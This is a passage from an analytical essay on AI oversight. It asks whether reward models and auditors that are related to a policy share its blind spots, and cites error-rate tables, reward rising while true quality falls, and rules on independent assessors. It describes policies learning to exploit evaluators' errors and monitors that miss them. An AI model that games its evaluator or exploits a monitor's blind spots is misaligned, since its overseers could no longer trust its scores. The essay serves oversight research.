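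These figures are weaker evidence about shared blind spots than they seem. The bound depends on the evaluator's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, and a related evaluator may do unusually badly on those. Zhou's experiment could hardly have shown this, because the policy answered in a format that suppressed its reasoning and got 80% of the problems wrong. Even if all of the evaluator's errors, on 7% of problems, had fallen among those, its error rate on them would have been 7/80, or about 9%.

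More can go wrong with a stronger policy. Suppose the policy is right on 90% of problems and the evaluator on 93%. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the average for pairs of models on the Helm leaderboard.

| Where the evaluator's errors fall | Evaluator's error rate on problems the policy got wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
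| Independently of the policy's | 7% | 4.2% |
| All on problems the policy got wrong | 70% | 42% |
| The same, but with wrong answers matching 97% of the time, as for two Llama models | 70% | 68% |

Numerical answers would probably match less often than these multiple-choice ones. When the evaluator answers first, how persuasive an error looks no longer matters, and nearly all the remaining risk is that both models make the same mistake. A difference in lineage may therefore help more with this procedure than without it. Zhou's pairing of a Gemma policy with a Qwen evaluator is an example of this combination, although the Qwen policy did nearly as well in that setting with its own network as the evaluator.

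The evaluator also has to be able to solve the problem. Zhou applied the procedure to selecting one program from 16 candidates, where an evaluator's acceptance rate had far exceeded the true pass rate. The excess fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter evaluator, but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, because most of the smaller evaluator's own programs were wrong. Essays and research plans also have no single answer to match. Zhou suggests that an evaluator could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but hasn't tried it.

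### Auditing instead of training

A developer could avoid the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found by keeping a related reward model for training and using a different evaluator only to check the results. In another part of their study, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers by one policy. The models' accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. So reward models that are poor for training a policy can still be good at judging its answers.

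Training also puts no pressure on the policy to fool an auditor, provided the auditor's verdicts are never used in training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after Claude's scores had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only the reward would have continued training.

However, a second evaluator can also accept errors that a policy learned from the first. Zhou's error rates give a rough estimate of what different auditors would have told the developer about the policy that trained on its own judgments. The policy's true accuracy was about 21% before training and 20% after.

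| Auditor | Accuracy it would have reported before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own model | 72% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3 4B, solving the problems itself | 21% | 20% |

On these problems, the auditor's method of checking mattered far more than its developer. All three auditors that only read the answers would have reported an improvement, including the two from other developers. The policy's own model would have given the right result if it had solved the problems itself.

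An auditor is most useful when it uses a different method from the reward model. The developer should also use it only to report results, not to choose between policies. If a developer trains 20 policies and releases the one the auditor scores highest, some of the auditor's errors will influence the choice, though far less than if the auditor had scored every answer in training.

### What current rules require

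No widely used AI law or standard appears to require a reward model to differ technically from the policy it trains. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be robust and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require the backup to have a different design. Its closest equivalent is a rule that two competent people must generally verify a match from a remote biometric identification system separately before anyone acts on it.

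Other rules concern who does the checking. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should bring in independent outside evaluators in many cases. A California law of the same year requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends assessors who didn't build the system. In Preckshot's terms, all of this is human diversity. A company could follow all these provisions and still train a model on that model's own judgments, as DeepSeek does for some tasks.

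Two leading developers gave outside assessors a similar kind of independence in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require them to remove certain narrow details from their reports but can't block publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

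These terms make it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome finding, which no choice of reward model could do. Whether the assessors will notice an error that the company's own evaluators miss depends more on the assessors' methods. Assessors who rerun experiments or inspect a model's internal workings add a different kind of evidence, while those who ask the developer's own model to read millions of its answers may share its blind spots. METR works with both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect the oversight of both.
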